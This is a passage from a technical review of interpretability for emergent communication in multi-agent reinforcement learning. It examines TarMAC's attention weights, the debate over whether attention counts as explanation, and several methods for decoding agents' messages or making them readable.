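- attention weight: αⱼᵢ = exp(sⱼᵢ) ÷ (sum of exp(sⱼₙ) over every agent n)
- what agent j takes in: cⱼ = sum of αⱼᵢ vᵢ over every agent i

Here q is the query, k is the signature and v is the value. The dot product qⱼ · kᵢ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the lists match. The second formula, called a softmax, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

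Suppose a team has four agents, and agent 4's query gives a score of 3 for agent 1 and 0 for everyone else, including itself. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e⁰ is 1, the four exponentials add up to 23.1. Agent 1 gets a weight of 20.1 ÷ 23.1 = 0.87 and the others get 0.04 each. In a CommNet-style average over all four, each would get 0.25.

Every agent still broadcasts to the whole team, and no message names a recipient. The signature only gives a message more weight for receivers whose queries match it. Das and colleagues give the example of a message effectively addressed to "cars travelling on the west to east road" rather than to car 2.

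An agent also gives a weight to its own message, and Das and colleagues found that this improved performance. They suggest it helps most when an agent has reached its goal and needs nothing from the others. The weights have to add up to 1, so without this option such an agent would have to take in messages it had no use for.

The agents can also exchange messages twice before acting. After the first round, each agent combines what it took in with its hidden state:

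hⱼ′ = tanh(W[cⱼ, hⱼ])

where W is a learned matrix and [cⱼ, hⱼ] is the two lists joined together. The agent then computes a new signature, query and value from hⱼ′, and the team repeats the exchange.

The weights are easier to compare between training runs than the vectors. If two teams learn the same signatures and queries but with the 16 numbers in a different order, their dot products are the same, and so are their weights. An analyst can therefore combine attention maps from separately trained teams, which would be risky with CommNet's communication vectors.

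But a weight is only relative. Scores of 0, −3, −3 and −3 give exactly the same weights as 3, 0, 0 and 0, so a weight of 0.87 can mean that a message matches the query well or that the others match it badly. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) describes a different attention-based system, in which an agent that is out of contact with all the others gives them equal weights. An analyst who saw only those weights might conclude that the agent was listening to everyone.

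A message with a large weight can also contribute less than one with a small weight. If agent 1 sends a value of 0.1 with a weight of 0.87 and agent 2 sends a value of 5 with a weight of 0.04, agent 1 adds about 0.09 to what agent 4 takes in, while agent 2 adds about 0.2.

### One episode in SHAPES

Das and colleagues' most detailed example comes from SHAPES, a game in which agents move around a picture of coloured shapes. Each agent has a target, such as "red" or "blue square". It sees its own coordinates and the 5 × 5 patch around it, and can move one cell at a time or stay put. At every step, the team's reward is the share of agents on their targets.

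In the published episode, agents 1 and 2 need red, agent 3 needs green and agent 4 needs blue:

| Step | Where the agents are | Who attends to whom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Agent 4 was on red at step 1, and agent 3 has found green | Agents 1 and 2 attend to agent 4, and agent 3 to itself |
| 6 | Agent 2 is passing over blue | Agent 4 attends to agent 2 |
| 8 | Agent 1 has found red | Agents 1 and 2 attend to agent 1 |
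| 21 | Everyone is on target | Each agent attends mostly to itself |

Das and colleagues attribute the high weight at step 6 to a match between agent 2's signature, which "likely encodes the color it observes", and agent 4's query, which encodes the colour it needs. In their account, agent 2's value then gives agent 4 the coordinates of the blue shape, which agent 4 reaches by step 21.

This is a conjecture about what the vectors contain, and the episode supports one half of it better than the other. At step 2, agent 3 is on green and agent 4 has just been on red, but agents 1 and 2 attend to agent 4. A signature that depends on the colour would explain this preference, but one that meant only "I have found a shape" would not. This is one episode, and Das and colleagues don't report how often the pattern occurs.

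The main evidence for the claim about coordinates is that agent 4 reached blue fifteen steps later. But agent 4 might well have found blue by searching on its own, since agents without a communication channel succeeded 69.1 per cent of the time in this version of the game. The value could also contain something vaguer than coordinates, such as which part of the picture to search, and agent 4 could then have found the shape with its own vision.

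Das and colleagues don't report testing either half of this conjecture, though both would be easy to test. To test the signatures, an experimenter could place a sender on red, green and blue in turn and record the weight it gets from receivers with each target. If the conjecture is right, the sender should get the highest weight from receivers that need the colour it is on. To test the values, the experimenter could keep agent 2's signature but replace its value with one that it sends from a blue shape elsewhere. Agent 4 should then walk to the wrong place.

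### Where attention improves the score

To test whether the attention weights matter, Das and colleagues also trained teams whose agents received a plain average of the messages. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs. The junction tasks use the rules of Sukhbaatar and colleagues' version, and the averaging teams in those tasks use CommNet. In House3D, a set of simulated buildings, four agents with only a first-person view had to find a fireplace.

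| Task | No channel | Plain average | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES, 30 × 30, all seek red | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| SHAPES, 50 × 50, all seek red | 83.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| SHAPES, 50 × 50, different targets | 69.1 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| House3D, all seek the fireplace | 62.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| Easy junction | 84.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Hard junction, one round | 74.1 | 78.9 | 84.6 |
| Hard junction, two rounds | – | – | 97.1 |

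Attention made no difference in SHAPES when all the agents were looking for red. Whatever helps one agent then helps them all, so a sender can judge whether its message is useful. It could send a value close to zero until it sees red, as CommNet's cars seem to do when they have nothing to report. When agents have different targets, the same message is useful to some receivers and useless to others, and the sender can't adjust a plain average to suit each of them.

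The results fit this explanation only loosely. With different targets, TarMAC beat averaging by 3.4 points, but the standard errors of the two scores were 2.5 and 2.1 points, so the gap is about as large as its uncertainty. Having a channel at all raised success by 13.3 points. In House3D, attention raised success by 4.6 points and cut the average journey from 101.3 to 82.5 steps, even though all four agents had the same target. Das and colleagues also describe a House3D episode in which an agent starts facing away from the fireplace, communicates with the others, turns round and walks towards it, but they don't report checking whether it would have turned round without communicating.

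On the hard junction, Das and colleagues describe one-round TarMAC as significantly better than CommNet. The gap is 5.7 points, with standard errors of 3.2 and 3.4, so this claim is also weaker than it sounds. A second round of communication raised success by another 12.5 points, well outside the margin of error.

That larger gain may not depend on attention. Das and colleagues did not test averaging with two rounds on the hard junction, but more recent runs on the easy junction suggest that it would have improved too. In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026) found that a second round helped both TarMAC and CommNet, with particularly large gains for CommNet and IC3Net, which both use averages.

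Attention can also help in games where agents partly compete. However, a softmax never gives a message a weight of exactly zero, so Das and colleagues point out that an agent's messages would always leak some information to its rivals. They combined TarMAC with IC3Net's gate, which lets an agent stay silent. In the largest version of the predator–prey game, the combination averaged 41.7 steps per episode, compared with 52.4 for IC3Net alone. A second round of communication reduced the average to 35.6.

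### Reading the junction maps

The hard junction task has four connected junctions and up to twenty cars. Das and colleagues mapped where cars braked and where they received attention from other cars. Cars tended to brake just before entering a junction. They received the most attention between their first and second junctions.

This makes sense, because a car in that stretch can report on the junction it has just left and is about to enter another. But the map averages over receivers, so it shows where the senders were, not which cars attended to them or whether those cars braked as a result. The CommNet map of where cars sent their longest vectors has a similar limitation.

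Das and colleagues also counted how many cars received an attention weight above 0.1 and compared this with the number of cars on the grid. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.49. It rose to 0.53 when they compared the number of cars with the attention count three steps later. They concluded that TarMAC adapts to the size of the team, and that the delay is the time the cars need to pass on information.

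Such a correlation could arise without targeting. If a car spread its attention evenly over the cars present, each would get 0.2 when there were five cars and 0.125 when there were eight. These weights are all above the 0.1 threshold, so the count would rise with traffic until it reached nine, the most cars that can each get a weight above 0.1. If the softmax also covers cars that have left the grid, the correlation is better evidence that agents have learned to ignore those cars, but it still doesn't show that they attend to the right cars among those present. The rise from 0.49 to 0.53 is also weak evidence for the explanation of the delay, because the number of cars changes little in three steps.

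A different experiment is more useful for decoding. Das and colleagues varied the length of the value on the hard junction and found that agents did almost as well with a single number as with 64. They suggest that the agents may divide the range of that number into enough intervals for all the meanings they need. Plotting the number against the sender's location and next action would be much simpler than interpreting CommNet's 50-number vectors, but Das and colleagues don't publish such a plot.

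Even when the value is a single number, each signature has 16 numbers and can carry content as well as routing information. Suppose a car sends a value of 0 and three others send 1. The first car then takes in 1 minus the weight it gives itself. If all four scores are 0, that is 0.75. If one of the other cars' signatures scores 3 instead, it is 0.96. The receiver can therefore detect the match even though the values haven't changed, and an analyst who decoded only the values would miss this.

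It is also unclear how reliably other researchers can reproduce the behaviour behind the maps. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 runs on the easy junction, one-round TarMAC succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent in the original paper and the 84.9 per cent that Das and colleagues reported there for cars with no communication channel. Success rose to 96 per cent when training also penalised messages that spread their content over many numbers. The same change raised CommNet's success from 74 to 90 per cent, so the low success rates may be due more to the training set-up than to attention.

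An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and Zhong, 2025), raises a doubt about how targeted TarMAC's communication is. They divided the similarity between agents' messages by the success rate. With one round of communication, TarMAC had the highest ratio of the five systems compared, at about 1.0. CommNet had 0.6 and IC3Net 0.5.

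The paper's text describes this as the similarity between messages from different agents, but the symbols in the formula stand for messages after weighting and adding. Either reading counts against precise targeting. If the senders' messages are much alike, it makes little difference whose message gets the most weight, and if what the receivers take in is much alike, they aren't selecting different senders. The measure covers only a small junction with five cars, where a shared warning might be all the cars need.

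### Is attention an explanation?

In 2019, language researchers publicly debated whether attention weights explain a network's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that give each word in a text an attention weight, then classify the text or answer a question about it. They argued that if the weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should produce different outputs.

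Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently match gradient-based measures of each word's importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the output. For short film reviews read by a recurrent network, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure was about 0.4. They also kept trained networks fixed and searched for very different weights that gave nearly the same output. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste". An alternative set emphasized "was" instead, and the predicted score stayed at 0.01. In many cases, even shuffling the weights at random changed the output very little.

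Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network, so it might be unable to produce a set of weights that someone finds for one text. They also argued that an explanation can be good without being the only one.

Their own tests gave mixed results. When they retrained networks with equal weights for all words, scores on two sets of news articles hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The score for recognising diabetes from hospital records fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

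They also trained whole networks to match the original outputs with attention weights as different as possible. On long film reviews, one such network scored 0.905, about the same as the original. But when they used its weights to guide a simpler network that looked at each word separately, the simpler network scored only 0.700, compared with 0.905 using the original weights and 0.863 using equal ones. This suggests the original weights did capture information about which words matter, although other weights could support equally good predictions.

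Das and colleagues' plain average in TarMAC is equivalent to Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test. By that test, attention maps can't explain the team's success in SHAPES when every agent seeks red, since the agents did just as well without attention. The published episode comes from the version with different targets, where the benefit of attention was small and uncertain. The evidence that attention helps is a little stronger in House3D and on the hard junction, although on the junction CommNet may differ from TarMAC in more than the weights.

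*TarMAC* does not include a test like Jain and Wallace's. An experimenter could run one by shuffling the attention weights in a trained team, keeping the values fixed, and recording how often the actions change. The result would need careful interpretation in the junction task because each car chooses only between gas and brake, and Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that many sets of weights can lead to the same answer when a network has only two answers to choose from.

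Jain and Wallace's explanation for their results is more worrying for TarMAC. They suspect that a recurrent network's internal state at one word can hold information about all the others, so a weight on "waste" is not a weight on that word alone. When a simple network processed each word separately, the correlation for short film reviews rose from about 0.4 to 0.69.

TarMAC's agents also have recurrent networks, and their hidden states contain information they took in earlier. A second round of communication makes the problem worse. Suppose agent 3 gets a weight of 0.87 from agent 2 in the first round, and agent 2 gets the same weight from agent 4 in the second. Agent 4's weight on agent 3 may be only 0.04 in both rounds, but agent 4 can still get most of its information from agent 3 through agent 2. This makes the weights hardest to interpret in the two-round system, which did best on the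 hard junction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes how the network reached its output. TarMAC's weights faithfully describe the arithmetic of a single round of communication, but they give only a plausible explanation of why agent 4 walked to the blue shape.

Later work on language models has not settled the wider argument over whether attention weights can serve as explanations. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considered it unlikely to be resolved soon. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) chose tasks where the weights did agree with other measures of importance, and still concluded that attention was not a suitable explanation. Their experiments with people measured whether attention explanations increased trust in a model and reliance on it, not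 whether the explanations were accurate.

### Changing the attention between agents

Researchers still often interpret attention between agents by eye. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* uses one agent's weights at three moments to argue that it attends to nearby agents and to those that communicate more often. In *Relational Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railway Markets* (2026), an attention map shows that the agents, which set prices for train services, gave much of their weight to their own services. The paper also trains a version with equal weights, which learned more slowly. This comparison shows that learned weights sped up training, but it doesn't test what any particular weight does.

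*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) blocks all attention between agents when they act, so that each attends only to itself. The part of the system that learns can still combine information from all the agents. According to the paper, this tests whether a policy optimised with communication still works when the agents act without it. The test can't show whose messages mattered, because it blocks them all at once.

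An experimenter can block a single sender by removing it from the softmax or by setting its value to zero, and the two methods change the receiver's input differently. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.87, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, agent 4 takes in about 8.8 if agent 1 sends a value of 10 and the others send 1. Removing agent 1 from the softmax raises the others' weights to ⅓ each, so agent 4 takes in 1. Setting agent 1's value to zero leaves the weights unchanged, so agent 4 takes in only 0.13. If agent 4 then behaves differently, the loss of agent 1's message may be the cause in either case, but after removal from the softmax, the others' larger weights may also be a cause.

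*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) shows that the choice of method can matter in practice. It compared the two methods by removing the influence of a fixed marker at the start of the input to a network that controls a robot. In all 15 starting states, taking the marker out of the softmax changed the robot's action less than setting the marker's value to zero did. But it disturbed the attention layers more, by 5.67 on average against 2.96. A small change in behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in the network's internal computation.

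Replacing a message with another real one avoids some of these difficulties. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* describes studies that tried several replacements in language-model agents, including no message, a message from a different example and one that the receiver had generated itself. Its own experiment controls what each module can attend to and uses interchange tests to identify the variable that the modules communicate. This is close to what an analysis of TarMAC would require, since it addresses both routing and content, but the paper studies a relay between language-model modules.

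The most direct test of who listens to whom also comes from language models. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's responses and answer again. They measured influence by how much more probable a peer's answer became relative to the reader's own previous answer. They then blocked every available attention path from the reader to its peers' messages. This removed essentially all the influence in two of the models they tested, but about a fifth remained in the third.

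The third model has recurrent layers as well as attention, and these carry information forward even when attention is blocked. TarMAC's agents also carry information forward, in their hidden states. By step 21 of the SHAPES episode, agent 4 is attending mostly to itself, but it may have reached the blue shape by following a message it received at step 6.

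## Can a protocol be decoded automatically, or trained to be readable?

Most attempts to decode DIAL, CommNet and TarMAC depended on a person noticing a pattern in a plot or table. To make this easier, some researchers let an algorithm search for rules after training, and others train the agents to send messages that are easier to read.

### A program that chooses whom to hear from

With TarMAC's attention, an agent always takes in something from every agent. *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication* (Inala, Yang and colleagues, 2021) replaces this kind of attention with a short program that selects only a few senders. The main aim was to reduce the number of messages, but a person can also read the program.

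In two of their tasks, groups of agents travel to assigned goals and try not to collide. Each agent can see roughly where the others are, but not where they are going. The method has three stages:

1. Train a transformer, a network built around attention, by reinforcement learning. Every agent hears from every other.
2. Record 300 episodes, and search for a program that would have led to nearly the same actions with fewer messages.
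3. Retrain the transformer using only the messages that the program selects.

The search in stage 2 is a form of program synthesis, which means generating a program automatically to meet a stated goal. It makes small random changes to a program and tends to keep those that raise its score:

score = −(difference from the transformer's actions) − λ × (most messages that any one agent sends and receives)

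Here λ sets how much each message costs. Gradient descent can't do this job because the number of messages changes in whole steps.

A program is a list of rules, each of which picks one sender. A rule filters the other agents by position, then takes either the one with the highest score or a random one. For two groups that swap sides, the search produced this program:

- Rule 1: among agents at an angle of at least −1.85 radians, choose the nearest.
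- Rule 2: among agents at least 3.41 units away, choose one at random.

Suppose agent A sees four others:

| Agent | Distance from A | Angle | Passes rule 1's filter | Passes rule 2's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 | −2.5 | No | No |
| C | 1.2 | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| D | 9 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 10 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Rule 1 picks C, and rule 2 picks D or E with equal probability. If rule 2 picks D, A hears only from C and D. The transformer still sets how much each counts. If it gave C a weight of 0.3 and D a weight of 0.1, the method scales these to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they add up to 1.

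Inala and colleagues explain that rule 2 selects an agent from the other group. But the rule uses only distance, so this explanation holds only while the groups are far apart. When the groups meet in the middle, the closest members of the other group no longer pass rule 2's filter, although rule 1 may select one of them.

The random choice spreads the work of sending messages across the agents. Agents that start close together see much the same thing, so without randomness they would tend to ask the same agent. When the researchers allowed only deterministic rules, the agents did about as well in both of these tasks, but a few had to send far more messages.

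The results come from 20 training runs and appear as bar charts without exact values. In the two tasks with assigned goals, the retrained agents did about as well as the full transformer while communicating much less. In a third task, where agents had to spread out over ten unassigned goals, the retrained agents did slightly worse than the full transformer and about as well as agents that heard only from their nearest neighbours.

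Without communication, the average loss in the third task was 4.13, where 0 means that the agents cover every goal. Ten agents that each committed to a random goal would leave about 3.5 goals uncovered on average (10 × 0.9¹⁰), so the baseline does worse than random choice, as in CommNet's lever game.

NeurIPS reviewers raised some fair objections to *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020). One called the hand-picked rules ad hoc and thought it misleading to describe two of them as a program. Another pointed out that many of the error bars overlapped. NeurIPS accepted the paper but suggested testing the method on a broader range of problems. The appendix includes a test in which each link between agents fails half the time, and the best program there needed four rules instead of two.

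The program explains only which agents each agent hears from. The messages are still vectors that a network computes, and Inala and colleagues leave the question of what the messages contain to future work. Their experiments do show that the choice of senders affects behaviour. In a task where up to four groups have to cross the same space, agents that heard only from their nearest neighbours took a long detour even when no other group was present, while agents that used the program went straight to their goals.

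### Finding rules in the messages

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* looks for rules about content. In its game, a speaker sees an image and sends a sequence of symbols, and a listener picks the image out of a set. The algorithm needs the messages and a list of each image's properties:

1. Choose a property, such as the first shape in the image, and group the messages by its value.
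2. In each group, find the positions where every message has the same symbol.
3. If several positions vary together, treat them as one combination.
4. Discard any position that has the same symbol in every group.

Suppose a speaker sends 3-7-1 and 3-7-2 for red images, and 3-5-1 and 3-5-2 for green ones. The first position is always 3, so the algorithm discards it. The second is 7 for red and 5 for green, which gives two rules. The third varies within each group, so it gives no rule about colour.

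The researchers first used simple drawings of two shapes, in which one shape lies in one of four directions from the other. For one way of processing the images, seven of the ten positions never changed. The algorithm found these patterns in the other three:

| Shapes in the drawing | Third symbol | Ninth symbol | Tenth symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two empty circles | 12 | Any | Any |
| Empty squares or crosses | 12 | 10 | Any |
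| Two filled squares | Any | Any | 10 |
| Two filled circles | Any | 10 | 10 |
| One filled square, one filled circle | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The rules work better from image to message than from message to image. A message with 10 in all three positions fits each of the last three rows, so a reader can't tell from it which filled shapes the speaker saw.

None of the rules involves direction, and the researchers concluded that the messages don't convey it. They may be right, but the algorithm could also have missed it, because it groups messages by one property at a time and can't detect a symbol whose meaning depends on two. For example, a symbol that was 1 for "filled and right" or "empty and up", and 0 for "filled and up" or "empty and right", would vary within every group. Kaszyński's agents mixed two properties in nearly half of their runs, so such a symbol is a real possibility here.

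The validation is limited. The researchers counted the rules (6, 8 or 10 for the drawings, depending on how the speaker processed the images) and compared the counts with a measure of whether similar images get similar messages. They don't report using the rules to predict new messages, or changing a symbol to see whether the listener picks a different image.

They also removed rare messages before looking for rules. For each combination of shapes and direction, they kept only messages that made up at least 15 per cent of the total. If a speaker used one message for 60 out of 100 drawings and three others for 14, 14 and 12, the filter would remove the messages for 40 drawings. The algorithm needs some such filter because a single unusual message can stop a position from being constant, but filtering makes the rules look more exact than the speaker's behaviour.

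The rules were also clearest for the drawings, but listeners picked the right image only 24 to 36 per cent of the time. With photographs of people, animals and round objects, listeners were right about 95 per cent of the time, but similar photographs did not get similar messages. The algorithm found between 12 and 25 rules per speaker, and for one speaker each rule linked a whole combination of symbols to a single value, such as "skateboarding". Such rules can't explain how a listener tells two photographs of skateboarders apart.

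### Decoding without seeing what the agents see

The pattern-finding algorithm needs to know what was in each image. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, ask what an outsider could learn without this information. Their outsider knows the rules of the game and records the agents' messages and actions, but can't see what the agents observe. In their game, a speaker sees which tile of a grid is the goal and sends a message to a listener, who walks to that tile. The team loses a point for every step.

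The outsider has to assume that the agents are rational, which here means that the listener always takes a shortest route. Suppose the grid has four columns and four rows, numbered from the top left, and the outsider records three episodes with the message 0011. The first sequence of moves is Cope and McBurney's example, and the other two are invented:

| Listener's moves | Possible columns for the goal | Possible rows for the goal |
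|---|---|---|
| Right, right, up | 3 or 4 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Left, up | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Down, down | Any | 3 or 4 |

A listener that moves right twice must end in column 3 or 4, and the other entries follow in the same way. Only the tile in column 3 and row 3 fits all three episodes, so 0011 means that tile. But if the listener ever went right and then left, no goal would fit, because the method assumes a rational listener, which would never do that. DDRQN's four-prisoner teams would break the same assumption, because they sometimes told the warden too early.

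Rational agents can still behave in different ways. Cope and McBurney sort the optimal policies into equivalence classes at two levels:

- Two teams have the same environment-level strategy if they take the same actions whenever they observe the same things.
- Two teams with the same environment-level strategy also have the same communication-level strategy if a relabelling turns one team's messages into the other's.

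Suppose the goal is one tile up and one tile to the right. "Up, right" and "right, up" are equally short, so they belong to different environment-level strategies. A speaker that says "go up" can work only with a listener that goes up first, whereas "go to tile 9" suits both listeners. On a grid of 25 tiles, the first speaker needs four messages and the second needs 25, so no relabelling can turn one code into the other. (The first speaker would also have to see where the listener is, which the speaker in this game can't do.)

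An outsider can't always tell such codes apart from the recorded data. If the listener starts from the same tile in every episode, "go up" and "go to the tile above" fit equally well, however many episodes the outsider records. The outsider would need episodes with other starting tiles to distinguish them.

The outsider also needs to consider the right environment-level strategy. An outsider who assumes that listeners always move sideways first will find that "up, right" fits no goal. Considering every optimal strategy avoids this mistake, but there can be a great many. Even a 5 × 5 grid has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners.

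Cope and McBurney therefore trained a neural network to decode the messages. It predicts the goal from the message, and the listener's starting tile from the message and the moves. It then simulates the episode with a policy that already plays the game well, and training adjusts the predictions until the simulated actions match the recorded ones.

On a 5 × 5 grid, the network identified 12 of the 25 goals exactly, was one step off for another 12, and was two steps off for the last one. The outsider's limited view doesn't explain these errors, because a simple count of moves would eventually identify every goal. A listener that starts in the first column reveals the lowest column the goal could be in, and one that starts in the last column reveals the highest. The same works for rows. The network trained on up to 512 new episodes at each of 20,000 steps, far more than such a count would need.

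The test was also easy in two ways. The recorded agents followed the same policy that the network used in its simulations, so the outsider already had the right strategy for acting in the environment. The messages came from a fixed list with one message per goal, rather than from a code the agents had developed themselves, and each message meant the same thing in every situation. The light in the switch riddle, by contrast, can mean different things on different days.

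### Tokens laid out like a map

Another approach is to make the protocol readable from the start. Karten and colleagues limited their agents to a small set of learned vectors, called prototypes, and compared these with one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and 0 everywhere else. Any two different one-hot vectors are the same distance apart, so those distances can't convey anything. The distances between prototypes can vary, and training can make use of this.

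In one task, a lost child on a 9 × 9 grid tells a parent its location. The agents used nine prototypes, each for a different patch of the grid, and prototypes that were close together tended to stand for nearby patches. The distance between two prototypes explained about half the variation in the distance between the places they stood for (r² ≈ 0.5), compared with none for one-hot vectors.

Karten and colleagues then replaced one agent with a person. After exclusions, 76 participants played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child. The tokens appeared on screen as numbered points arranged by the distances between the prototypes. The one-hot group saw the same arrangement but with the meanings shuffled at random for each person, so the experiment compared a useful arrangement with a scrambled one.

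| | Prototypes | One-hot |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps to find the child, both roles | 12.74 | 13.64 |
| Human plays the child and sends the token | 13.09 | 14.54 |

Only the human child did significantly better with prototypes. Judging by the two averages, teams with a human parent needed about 12.4 steps with prototypes and 12.7 with one-hot tokens. This fits poorly with the claim that prototypes are easier to read, because the parent has to interpret the message. Karten and colleagues suggest that a human parent keeps exploring after an unhelpful message, while an agent parent doesn't, so a human child's mistakes do more harm.

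The evidence of learning is also indirect. Teams did not measurably improve over the 20 rounds, but participants responded faster. For human children, the correlation between round number and response time was −0.24 with prototypes and −0.08 with one-hot tokens. Practice with the screen would speed people up in both groups, so the difference between the correlations suggests that prototypes were easier to learn, though both correlations are weak.

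Karten and colleagues also limited how often agents could speak. Their agents first learned to communicate at every step, and were then penalised according to how far their rate of speaking was from a set budget. In a second experiment, 126 people each drove one car through the traffic junction while agents drove the others. They succeeded in 74.6 per cent of rounds when the agents spoke at every step, 80.1 per cent when the agents spoke about half the time, and 79.1 per cent when the agents had a budget of 30 per cent.

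This suggests that people cope better with fewer messages, but it doesn't show whether they can read the tokens, because a program translated each message into warning triangles on the screen. The translation was based on the researchers' own analysis of where cars were when they sent each message.

### Words for shapes and colours

*Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (Bhardwaj, 2025) presents Differentiable Inter-Agent Transformers (DIAT), in which the speaker and the listener are separate transformers that share a reward. No gradient passes from the listener to the speaker, so in this respect DIAT is closer to RIAL than to DIAL, despite its name. The speaker adds one letter per turn, up to four, and the listener guesses after each letter, with a higher reward for quick answers.

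In the main experiment, the speaker sees one of six shapes in red or blue and has six letters. Bhardwaj lists these words:

| Colour | Diagonal cross | Square | Vertical line | Horizontal line | Upright cross | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | e | d | b | bb, bbb | be | ee, eee |
| Blue | a | f | c | cc, ccc | ca | aa, aaa |

Swapping e for a, d for f and b for c turns every red word into the blue word for the same shape, so a reader needs to learn only six words and three swaps.

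The separate lists of words by colour and by shape are less consistent. They include "ffd" for a square, which mixes a blue letter with a red one, and "cabc" for something blue, even though b is a red letter. Bhardwaj doesn't report how often the agents used these words.

Bhardwaj also sees meaning in how the letters combine. The words for the two lines share a letter, and the word for an upright cross joins the words for a vertical line and a diagonal cross. But each letter is itself a word for some shape, so any longer word will look like a combination of shapes. This reading would also make a T two diagonal crosses, which doesn't describe its shape.

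The game can explain the word lengths. Six letters allow only six one-letter words for the twelve pictures, and the agents used all six. The other pictures need a second letter, from which the listener also learns that its first guess was wrong. The three-letter "synonyms" may come from rounds in which the second guess was wrong too.

The plots in the paper add little to this. They use t-SNE, a method for drawing long vectors as points on a flat map, to show how each agent represents the six letters. The listener's plot separates the three red letters from the three blue ones, but the speaker's plot does not. Six letters can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a random division would match the colours one time in ten.

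The table of words is better evidence than the plots. The listener sees only the letters, so it can't consistently name the right shape and colour without using them. Bhardwaj doesn't report changing a message, but if the speaker sees a red T and an experimenter replaces "ee" with "aa", the listener should answer "blue T".

The words became less readable as the tasks grew. In a simpler naming game with ten items and three letters, the agents found a word for nine of the items. When Bhardwaj greatly increased the number of items and letters, only a small share of the items got consistent words.

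In another task, an observer sends three letters to guide a rescuer to a survivor on a 3 × 3 grid. The observer had 27 possible messages for nine positions, but learned to indicate only two areas, one with AAA and the other with CCC. The rescuer found the survivor 65 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for a baseline. When an obstacle appeared at random, the agents didn't settle on a stable code, and the rescuer found the survivor 39 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the baseline.

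### What readability costs, and whether the rules can play the game

Analysing the messages after training costs no reward, because it leaves the agents as they were. Restricting the messages can reduce reward, and Karten and colleagues measured by how much. The table gives averages from three training runs:

| Task | Unrestricted vectors | Prototypes | Prototypes with a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
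| Easy junction, success | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| Medium junction, success | 99.7% | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| Predator–prey, 5 × 5, reward | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.07 |
| Predator–prey, 10 × 10, reward | 7.64 | 7.13 | 7.22 |

Prototypes reduce performance only slightly in most of these tasks. On the medium junction, though, they raised the failure rate from 0.3 to 4.1 per cent, which would matter a great deal for real cars. Prototypes with an ordinary learned gate did much worse in predator–prey, with rewards of 0.94 and 5.69, so performance also depends on how the agents learn to stay silent. Bhardwaj doesn't compare DIAT with agents that use an unrestricted channel, so how much it reduces performance is unknown.

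Inala and colleagues came closest to running the substitution test, in which a written rule replaces the networks. They used a program in place of the transformer's choice of senders, and the agents did well only after retraining. The program is therefore a poor description of how the original agents used their messages. It describes the retrained agents' routing exactly, because it does the routing, but networks still write the messages and choose the actions.

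The rules found in the drawings game could not replace the speaker, because they don't determine every symbol, and they don't cover the listener. Cope and McBurney's decoder gives one tile for each message, but a listener that relied on it would walk to the wrong tile for 13 of the 25 goals and lose a point for every step until it found the right one.

Karten and colleagues' nine prototypes could be turned into a short program for the lost-child task. The child would send the token for its patch, and the parent would go there and search. Karten and colleagues don't report trying this. Writing such a program for the junction task would be harder, because the cars also rely on what they remember from earlier messages.

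Bhardwaj's table has the best chance of passing. A program that used the shortest word for each picture would always get the right answer within two letters. It would earn 2.5 points per round before discounting, assuming a round continues until the listener gets both the shape and the colour right. Bhardwaj reports the networks' accuracy only as a graph, so we can't compare the program with them exactly.

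The published reward also gives a higher score to a different code. Suppose each letter stood for a shape, and the listener always guessed red first and blue second. Red shapes would earn 2.5 points, and blue shapes would earn 3.5 because the game gives 1 point for naming the right shape in the wrong colour. The average would be 3 points, half a point more than with the words in the table, and a reader would have only six words to learn.

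## When does a small task yield a fully interpretable protocol?

The six-line rule for the three-prisoner switch riddle is the nearest thing so far to a fully interpretable protocol. Five features of the riddle might explain why researchers could decode it:

1. The facts that the agents need to convey are few enough to list.
2. The channel has about as many signals as there are facts.
3. The messages are discrete.
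4. Each receiver hears one sender at a time.
5. All the good solutions are relabellings of one another.

The first four features are not enough to yield a fully interpretable protocol. The hats riddle with twelve prisoners has all of them. The first prisoner needs to convey only whether the number of blue hats is even or odd, has two possible answers, and speaks alone, and the best strategy can be stated in a sentence. But the first prisoner's answer matched parity only 52.6 per cent of the time, and nobody has decoded what the agents did instead. The riddle lacks the fifth feature, because other codes score almost as well as parity.

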